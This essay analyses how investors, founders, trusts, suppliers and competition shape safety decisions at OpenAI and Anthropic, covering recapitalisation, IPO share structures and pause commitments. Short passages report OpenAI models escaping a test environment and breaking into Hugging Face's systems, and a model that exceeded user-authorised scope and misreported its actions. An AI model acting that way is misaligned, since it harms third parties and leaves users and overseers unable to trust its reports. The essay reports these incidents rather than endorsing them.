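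All shareholders now own ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit Foundation would have received everything above the caps. It now gets its proportion of any gain, and a warrant gives it additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation is therefore more certain to receive a large sum, but it has given up much of what it would have received if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable.

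Microsoft had never had a vote on OpenAI's board, but its earlier contracts gave it bargaining power. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* points out that Microsoft could have blocked the recapitalisation, and it negotiated terms for its consent. It kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and Fortune (2025) reports that this includes AGI, which the earlier licence had excluded. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, nearly twice the value of Microsoft's stake. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

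### What OpenAI's investors still can't do

The Foundation appoints all the company's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it keeps this right as long as it holds a special class of share, and only its own board can give up those shares. The Foundation can also block a sale of the company, any change to the company's stated mission and, with limited exceptions, any new shares that can vote for directors. A hostile bidder or activist fund could therefore buy a large stake without being able to choose the board.

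On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, without the balancing normally required of a PBC's directors. If delaying a dangerous model would cost OpenAI's shareholders $5 billion, the directors must not consider that loss. The Foundation also has a safety and security committee, which can stop a release even if OpenAI's risk rules would allow it.

State officials can help enforce these terms. In most PBCs only shareholders can sue over the mission, but OpenAI also signed an agreement with California's attorney general. A San Francisco court would resolve disputes about that agreement. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or weakens its right to appoint directors. The attorney general could use that time to go to court but has no automatic veto.

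These limits are weaker because mostly the same people run both organisations. When the recapitalisation closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. It had not named one by September 2026, about a month before the deadline, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the original conversion. The campaign also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company, and notes that OpenAI hasn't explained which decisions count as safety and security. For example, a decision about how much computing power to give safety researchers could count as a safety matter or a budget matter.

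Like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the OpenAI Foundation has a financial interest in its company. It owns 26% of the shares, so it loses $2.6 billion if a safety measure reduces the company's value by $10 billion.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence has since appeared. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. In September 2026, OpenAI also shelved a model after it fell short in safety tests.

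In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that it was not necessary to stop them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about the earlier warnings. The incident gives a reason to doubt that part-time directors can closely supervise such decisions, though it doesn't show that investors or commercial pressure influenced them.

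### OpenAI's case for raising the money

OpenAI argues that capital serves its mission. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the more the company succeeds, the more the OpenAI Foundation's stake will be worth and the more good work the Foundation can pay for. The Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. OpenAI also says that advanced AI requires enormous amounts of computing, so an organisation that can't pay for it will have little influence over how the technology develops.

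The need for capital is a strong argument against remaining an ordinary nonprofit. Donors had given OpenAI about $135 million, and it now loses more than that in two days. But the argument justifies raising money only if OpenAI needs to be among the leading developers. Its charter allows that it may not, because it commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and help it, if that project comes close to building AGI first.

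The argument also has no obvious limit. If the mission depends on being among the leading developers, directors can defend almost any concession that helps the company keep raising money, as the directors in Weiss's example do. OpenAI did resist one concession by keeping the nonprofit in control, but only after the attorneys general and the public objected. The Foundation can spend more if the company succeeds, but its grants may not make up for harm the company does in the process.

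### The 2026 rounds and the delayed listing

In March 2026 OpenAI obtained commitments of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Some of this money was conditional. Amazon, for instance, agreed to invest $50 billion but held back $35 billion until OpenAI met certain conditions. In June OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing.

By autumn investors were less eager. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered these targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had secured about $11 billion by early November, as HedgeCo.Net reports in *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), but had not completed the round by 1 December.

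OpenAI still spends far more than it earns. The Next Web reported in November that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. At that rate, $20 billion would cover less than six months of losses. Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal, that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI, however, says its revenue is growing rapidly.

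The March commitments, if investors pay them in full, would cover almost three years of losses at the third-quarter rate, so OpenAI isn't about to run out of cash. But it also has to pay for new computing capacity, so it can't ignore investors for long. The new investors would own only about 1.6% of the company for their $20 billion, so they would influence it mainly by deciding whether to invest again.

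OpenAI now expects to list its shares in the first half of 2027. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. By September, OpenAI had ruled out a 2026 listing and was citing safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Both reasons may be genuine. Weak demand for OpenAI's funding round makes an early listing less attractive, but it doesn't explain the September decision, because OpenAI lowered its funding targets only in October.

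## Which pressures reach Anthropic now that its shares are traded?

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude and competes with OpenAI, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It has been a for-profit company since 2021, so it never had to accommodate investors within a charity, as OpenAI did. It is a public benefit corporation, and its charter states that its public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

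Anthropic sold 1.1 billion new shares to the public at $83 each, raising $91.6 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price, and the founders sold about $2 billion of their own. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees. According to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, the price valued the company at $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it has promised to staff and others.

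### Who votes on what

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC before the listing, describes five classes of share. The public can buy only Class A, which carries one vote per share. Class N carries the same claim on profit but no vote, except where the law requires one. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, and both hold Class N. If they sell to an unrelated buyer, the shares become Class A.

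The other three classes carry votes but no claim on profit. A company owned by the seven founders holds the single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and in the election of three of the seven directors. Class A holders split the other 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees without a financial stake, holds the single Class T share and elects the other four directors. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor.

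The trust has a majority of four seats out of seven, but it chooses only three of those directors by itself. It nominates the fourth, and according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the board's nominating committee has to approve that director's appointment or removal. The founders will probably control this committee, and one of them, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, sits on it. If the three directors the founders elect wanted to release a model and the trust's three wanted to delay it, the trust's fourth nominee would cast the deciding vote, and the trust could not replace that person without the committee's consent.

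The founders' power also has limits. If a majority of them can't agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it follows the Class A holders' vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. With seven founders, a deadlock would require at least one abstention, but if one founder left, the other six could split evenly. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

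### Takeovers, activists and index funds

A hostile takeover is practically impossible while the founders' share exists. A bidder that bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general votes and could not elect any directors unless the founders were deadlocked, in which case it would win only three seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic will have a staggered board once the founders' share is gone. The trust will still elect the majority of directors.

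Anthropic could still agree to sell itself, but a merger normally needs a shareholder vote, which the founders can block. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that public benefit status would also help directors refuse a generous bid. In his view, Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by rejecting Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. Airgas's directors could refuse a bid because they considered it too low, but Twitter's would have found it hard to argue that Musk's offer was too low. Directors of a public benefit corporation can cite the mission as a reason to refuse, and the MPower ruling suggests that a court would accept it.

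An activist hedge fund could buy Class A shares, although 5% of the whole company would cost about $55 billion. It couldn't use an activist's main threat, replacing directors, because Anthropic's filing says Class A holders generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote". It could still criticise the company in public. Meta faced such criticism shortly before Mark Zuckerberg cut jobs there. He owned about 13% of Meta at the time, and Anthropic's founders together own about the same proportion of their company.

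Investors can also sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. At the offering price, about 24,000 shares would meet the $2 million threshold for suing, but the legal test is lenient, so an informed board without conflicts of interest faces little risk.

Index funds will probably own a lot of Anthropic's stock but have almost no say in its decisions. Under Nasdaq's new rules, the company could join the Nasdaq-100 from mid-December, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares. If the Big Three fund managers eventually held 22% of Class A, roughly their share of a typical large company in 2021, they would have 11% of the general votes. Those votes would matter only if the founders were deadlocked. The funds' purchases would support the share price regardless of how much Anthropic spent on its mission.

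### What founders and staff gain from a high share price

Pay in shares still gives Anthropic's staff a strong interest in profit. From the first day of trading, current and former staff and directors, except the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, worth $26 billion at the offering price. The first trade was at $111.50 and the shares closed the next day at $88.91, so the value of an employee's 10,000 shares would have fallen by about $226,000.

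Existing shareholders can sell the rest in stages until November 2027. Several stages come after Anthropic publishes financial results, including one that frees up to 1.7 billion shares after the 2026 annual results. Jeremy Stein's model predicts short-sighted decisions in this situation. Staff who planned to sell in March would lose more from a safety delay announced in February than from one announced in April.

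Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. All seven have pledged to give most of this away. Ortutay reports that the pledge covers 80% of their wealth, while Lichtenberg reports that it covers 80% of their Anthropic shares. If a safety measure lowered the share price by $10, each founder's holding would lose about $2.4 billion. If 80% of the shares were going to charity, the founder would bear $480 million of that loss and the charities the other $1.92 billion.

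The pledges therefore make the founders less likely to put profit first for their own benefit, but don't remove the incentive entirely. Someone who expects their donations to save many lives may care about the $1.92 billion at least as much as the $480 million. Anthropic has created a similar conflict by putting 847 million non-voting shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund for public benefit. A decision that lowers the share price also reduces what this fund can give away.

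Founders who give away shares usually lose votes, but the Class F share prevents this. After donating 80% of their holdings, Anthropic's founders would own about 2.5% of the company but keep 50.1% of the general votes. If the company then gave up $10 billion in value, they would bear only about $250 million of the loss. This makes it easier for them to spend on the mission, but also to waste other shareholders' money, which research on dual-class companies suggests is a real risk.

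### Does Anthropic still need investors' money?

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) forecasts that the company will burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market. Both could be right, because the forecast covers a later period.

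Anthropic was close to breaking even, according to the prospectus figures that Bercea reports. It had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.8 billion for the first half, but most of that was an accounting charge, recorded because the notes that investors could convert into its shares rose in value as the company did.

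At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The money from the listing would bring this to almost $250 billion, not counting anything it earned or spent in between. That would cover a century of operating losses at the third quarter's rate.

However, Anthropic's bills are about to grow. It has committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. In October, Mowshowitz estimated the total commitment at roughly $800 billion. Most of the difference comes from agreements that Anthropic had signed or amended since September, which added $105.7 billion in the final prospectus.

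New investors have little power over Anthropic for now, because it can refuse their terms and live on its cash. That could change if its revenue fell short. In October its annualised revenue was about $81 billion. If a long delay in releasing models cut this by a fifth, to about $65 billion, revenue would not cover the year's $70.7 billion of commitments, let alone salaries. Anthropic's cash could fill the gap at first, but its contracts with Google and Microsoft run until 2033, and the one with Amazon until 2036.

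Anthropic's commitments to rent computers act on its managers much as Jensen thought debt did, because the board can't stop paying without breaking a contract. Anthropic therefore needs customers to keep spending more, even if no investor can vote against its directors.

### What the suppliers can do

Seven companies bought non-voting shares alongside the listing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), five of them already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their power comes mainly from contracts, which the founders' votes and the trust's directors can't override.

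Broadcom, for example, has agreed to accept rent for its chips in notes instead of cash, up to $42 billion. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt rather than paying it each quarter. Notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period carry 13%. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would cost Anthropic about $430 million more in the first year.

Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, a form of staged financing. A safety measure that slowed sales could therefore delay the money. Anthropic blacked out the targets in its public filing, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are. AMD's investment depends instead on the delivery and use of its chips.

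In the listing, Google bought about $10 billion of new shares and AMD bought $2.5 billion, as part of the money they had already promised. Anthropic received this money without having to meet the original conditions. The purchases cut Google's remaining commitment from $20 billion to $10 billion and AMD's from $5 billion to $2.5 billion.

Like other suppliers that invest in a customer, these companies have more reason to object to a pause that reduces orders than to a mission that costs shareholders money. Google's interests are more complicated because it sells rival AI models as well as computing power, so it could gain customers if Anthropic slowed down. As Zinner points out, having these contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to influence Anthropic. But the rights give suppliers more ways to press the company than ordinary shareholders have.

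### Who can overrule the trust?

Before the listing, outsiders knew that stockholders had some way to overrule the trust, but the details were secret. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Some critics feared that Amazon and Google, with their large stakes, might help reach the supermajority required to overrule the trust.

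As late as 7 October 2026, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the charter that let stockholders overrule the trust without its consent, and presumed that the unpublished trust agreement gave them that power. An earlier critique, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, also raised a concern about a clause that lets long-standing stockholders with a large enough stake enforce the agreement. That clause seems less alarming, because an independent adviser told the critic that it was normal in Delaware and would matter only if the trust broke its own rules.

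A good reason for some kind of override is that the trustees choose their own successors, so nobody else could easily correct them if they began to harm the company or its mission. Jesse Fried made a similar point to Fortune (2026), calling the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's "ill-considered".

Anthropic published the trust agreement with its October filing. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. The earlier fear about Amazon and Google looks out of date, because their shares carry no general votes and no group of outside investors can win a general vote against the founders. The final prospectus kept the trust's right to elect four directors, so the founders' new share did not by itself abolish the trust's powers.

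If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the trust are also among those who would gain most from a high share price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned about employees' power at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and they might use their votes to help the founders defeat the trust. How much this weakens the trust depends on how many employees would have to agree and whether they care more about the mission or their shares.

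Fried and Reiter would give outside investors the power to dismiss guardians, and the change also makes Anthropic a weaker example of that power. An override that needs the founders' support gives those investors much less protection. It could restrain the trustees, but it wouldn't help investors who thought the founders were spending too much on the mission.

### Would anyone use the power to resist?

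Anthropic presents its structure as a way to keep commercial pressure from overwhelming its mission. When it announced that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. They own no shares and are independent of its managers and investors. Anthropic also reports each year on its progress toward its public benefit, and the trust adds a commentary.

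But the company largely decides for itself how to measure that benefit, and the trust can't directly order it to do anything. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. Gadinis points out that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to remove them, which takes effort, and might not be able to remove a majority. He expects investors' questions to be as useful a check as the formal structure. Those questions could also add to the pressure for profit, since investors will ask about sales at least as often as about safety.

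The trust has been slow to use the power it does have. One of its four board seats became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors couldn't outvote the others. Earlier vacancies among the trustees had also lasted months. These delays don't show that the trustees gave in to investors, but the empty board seat limited their ability to restrain the company.

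Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members come from global health, national security policy, economics and physics, which somewhat supports that view. They may still be good judges of whether a company is keeping its promises, and they could take technical advice.

Unlike the directors in Bebchuk and Tallarita's research, who personally gained from a higher share price, the trustees own no shares. Tallarita has since discussed Anthropic's filing as an experiment in corporate governance in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, an interview with Frazier (2026). His earlier work with Bebchuk suggests asking what would reward the trustees for a difficult confrontation with the founders. The trustees have no money to lose by starting one, but they also have nothing to gain, and the founders know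 far more about the business.

The founders have better means to resist investors than the trustees do, and some evidence suggests that they will sometimes accept commercial risk for the sake of a principle. Anthropic limits the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In early 2026 the US Department of War suggested that it could legally compel the company to remove those limits, and Anthropic warns in its filing that such disputes could cost it revenue. However, the dispute began while Anthropic was still private, before its staff could watch the value of their shares change every day.

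## Does competition among AI developers punish restraint?

Anthropic's founders can outvote its shareholders, but they can't stop customers from switching to OpenAI or Google. A developer with no shareholders would have the same problem, because it would need customers' money to build its next model.

### How revenue turns into better models

An AI developer sells access to its models and spends much of the revenue on computing power. This lets it train a better model, which attracts more customers and brings in money for still more computing power.

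Suppose two developers each start with revenue of $10 billion a year. One triples its revenue every year. The other is just as capable, but it tests its models for longer and turns away some business, so its revenue grows 2.5-fold each year. After three years, the first has annual revenue of $270 billion and the second $156 billion. The slower developer's share of their combined revenue has fallen from half to 37%, although its revenue has grown almost sixteenfold. In the earlier example of market selection, where two firms grew at 10% and 8% a year, the slower firm's share took 25 years to fall to 39%.

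A single delay does less damage than slower growth. If the careful developer loses one month and then triples its revenue every year like its rival, its share drops to about 48% and stays there. But the gap will widen if the lost revenue leaves the developer with less computing power and therefore worse models.

The example assumes that extra computing power keeps improving models and that customers quickly move to the better one. Its most doubtful assumption is that restraint slows growth. A bank may pay more for a model it can trust, which would cover the cost of the extra testing.

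Having no investors does little to protect a developer from this race. The nonprofit steelmaker in the earlier example could spend on a social purpose the money its competitors had to pay their investors. But OpenAI isn't paying out profits, and it can spend investors' money on top of what customers pay. If two developers each have $50 billion in revenue and one raises another $50 billion, that developer has twice as much to spend as the other. This competition pushes developers toward revenue and growth more than profit, as OpenAI's losses suggest.

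### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company thinks increasingly capable models need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. In 2024, the company restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

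Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter safeguards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic promised to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest.

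Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It also cited competition, arguing in the policy that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

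This is direct evidence that rivalry can weaken a safety commitment, but Anthropic was responding to a disadvantage it expected. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and that it had introduced its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. The change also does not show that investors were behind it. A developer owned entirely by a charity could reason the same way if it believed the world would be safer with a careful company among the leaders, but a company that simply wanted more revenue could use the same argument.

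Shortly before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and the effort to keep revenue growing tenfold a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). At that rate, a month's delay leaves revenue about 17% lower than it would otherwise have been. Amodei had also said that Anthropic would "lose and stop existing as a company" if it sat on the sidelines. The company had just raised $30 billion, so it was in no immediate danger, but he evidently thought a long pause could put it out of business.

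OpenAI had already allowed itself a similar exception. In April 2025 it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The change in xAI's legal form is weaker evidence. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by May 2024, little more than a year after he founded it. Public benefit status does little to make directors pursue a mission, and CNBC's report does not show that competition was the reason for the change.

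### The Pentagon finds another supplier

Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies can do much good, because "unguarded" firms will rush to take the profitable opportunities that "guarded" ones give up. If Anthropic refuses a contract and a rival does identical work, Anthropic loses the money and nobody is safer. Its refusal helps only if the rival delivers later, provides something less capable or accepts stricter limits.

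A test came within days of Anthropic's policy change. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. When Anthropic would not agree, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately and said it contained similar limits, so Anthropic's refusal may have achieved something even though a rival took the work.

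The contract was small for Anthropic. Even if all $200 million had come in one year, it would have been about 1.4% of the company's annualised revenue, then $14 billion. The supply-chain label was a bigger threat, and Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But its annualised revenue reached about $81 billion by October. The dispute also brought it favourable publicity, and Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps. Anthropic couldn't have counted on that when it refused, so its refusal is fairly good evidence that it would risk money for a principle.

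The law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg think OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures help explain their different responses (*Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). They argue that OpenAI can present a military contract as income for its foundation's charitable work, while Anthropic has to justify the same contract as part of building safe AI. That contrast has since weakened because Anthropic has also put shares into a fund for public benefit.

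### Holding back Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The restriction lasted about two months. Anthropic's revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so if a general release would have raised it by 10%, waiting cost about $540 million in revenue. The 10% is an assumption, and Anthropic would have needed a lot of computing power to serve the extra customers.

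Waiting also helped Anthropic commercially. It introduced the model to large organisations, strengthened the company's reputation for caution and reduced the chance that someone would use its newest product in a major attack. But the danger was also real. The research group Epoch AI found in June that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A company that far ahead can probably wait two months without losing its lead, so the episode is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

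OpenAI, like Anthropic, held back some of what it could have sold. In August it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming model, Astra, and slowed the release to test it further (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI offered it first to a limited set of organisations and kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic's example may have influenced these decisions, but so may the Trump administration, which in June had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model and approve access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026).

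### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also slowed its research that summer, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring of models, which added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

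For a company whose revenue triples every year, a delay that pushed sales back by two weeks would lower revenue by about 4%. That is a real cost, but OpenAI had strong reasons to accept it. Its models had just attacked another company, and Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action against developers that didn't slow down, as TechSpot notes.

In September OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and reported the actions it had taken.

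OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited at most about six weeks longer for an upgrade. The company was taking in about $3.3 billion a month. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised that by 5%, the decision cost roughly $230 million. The figure may be lower, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month and customers already had a new model. It could also be higher, because not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed to OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn, though stronger competition or weaker demand could have contributed too.

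Cancelling the release also made business sense. People who let an AI agent into their email and files don't want one that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day. The decision shows that competition doesn't force OpenAI to release every model as soon as it can. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers liked and that endangered only other people.

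### Are Google and Meta more careful?

Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from advertising profits, although both have also borrowed to build data centres. In 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion and Meta about $60 billion. Their founders hold most of the shareholder votes. If developers hurried mainly because they needed investors' money, Google and Meta should be more cautious than OpenAI and Anthropic.

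There is little sign that AI developers are free from competitive pressure to weaken their commitments. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI lab Google DeepMind, cited a global competition for leadership in AI. That month Google DeepMind also added a statement to its safety framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic made its own commitments conditional on competitors a year later, when it still needed outside money.

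Mark Zuckerberg has used his freedom at Meta to move faster. He said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that building superintelligence too slowly was the bigger risk.

Four companies are too few to separate the effect of funding from other factors. Google has a search business that AI could undermine, so falling behind might cost it existing profits. OpenAI and Anthropic also publicise their pauses, while Google or Meta may have delayed models without announcing it. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that a developer with its own money will be more careful. Founders who control the votes can choose caution, but they may choose speed if they fear losing the race.

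### Why common rules change the calculation

Suppose two developers each earn $100 billion a year. Extra safety work costs a developer $10 billion, and one that does it alone also loses $15 billion of business to the other. Each values the reduced risk of disaster at $8 billion for every developer that does the work.

If neither developer does the work, both end up with $100 billion. If both do it, each ends up with the equivalent of $106 billion, after subtracting $10 billion and adding $16 billion for lower risk. If only one does it, that developer ends up with $83 billion and its rival with $123 billion. Each therefore does better by skipping the work, whatever the other does, so both end up with $100 billion even though they would prefer $106 billion.

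A rule that binds both developers solves this problem. Safety work still costs $10 billion, but neither developer loses $15 billion of business by doing it. A developer that placed no value on the reduced risk would still object, because the rule would leave it with $90 billion.

This helps to explain why companies that won't promise to stop development on their own have asked for rules that could make every developer stop. In June 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic in calling for coordinated action, and proposed an international organisation that could help slow development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown.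 Signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei, according to Notebookcheck.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane (2026) asked for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. A company gives up little by asking for rules that don't yet exist, so these appeals are weak evidence of what it would accept. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI later proposed that developers prove their safeguards work before crossing agreed limits, but left open an important detail, the exact threshold.

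California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. This makes companies easier to compare, but if each still chooses its own standard, a careful developer can lose business to a lax one. Developers could agree on a shared standard, but a pact between competitors to slow down might break antitrust law. Texas made a similar accusation against the Big Three asset managers, which it said had organised a coal cartel. Developers would also need a way to check on one another. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence about their safeguards. Companies have reason to keep that evidence secret, but outside inspectors could provide it. If a capable developer in another country stays outside the rules, the $15 billion of business can go there instead.
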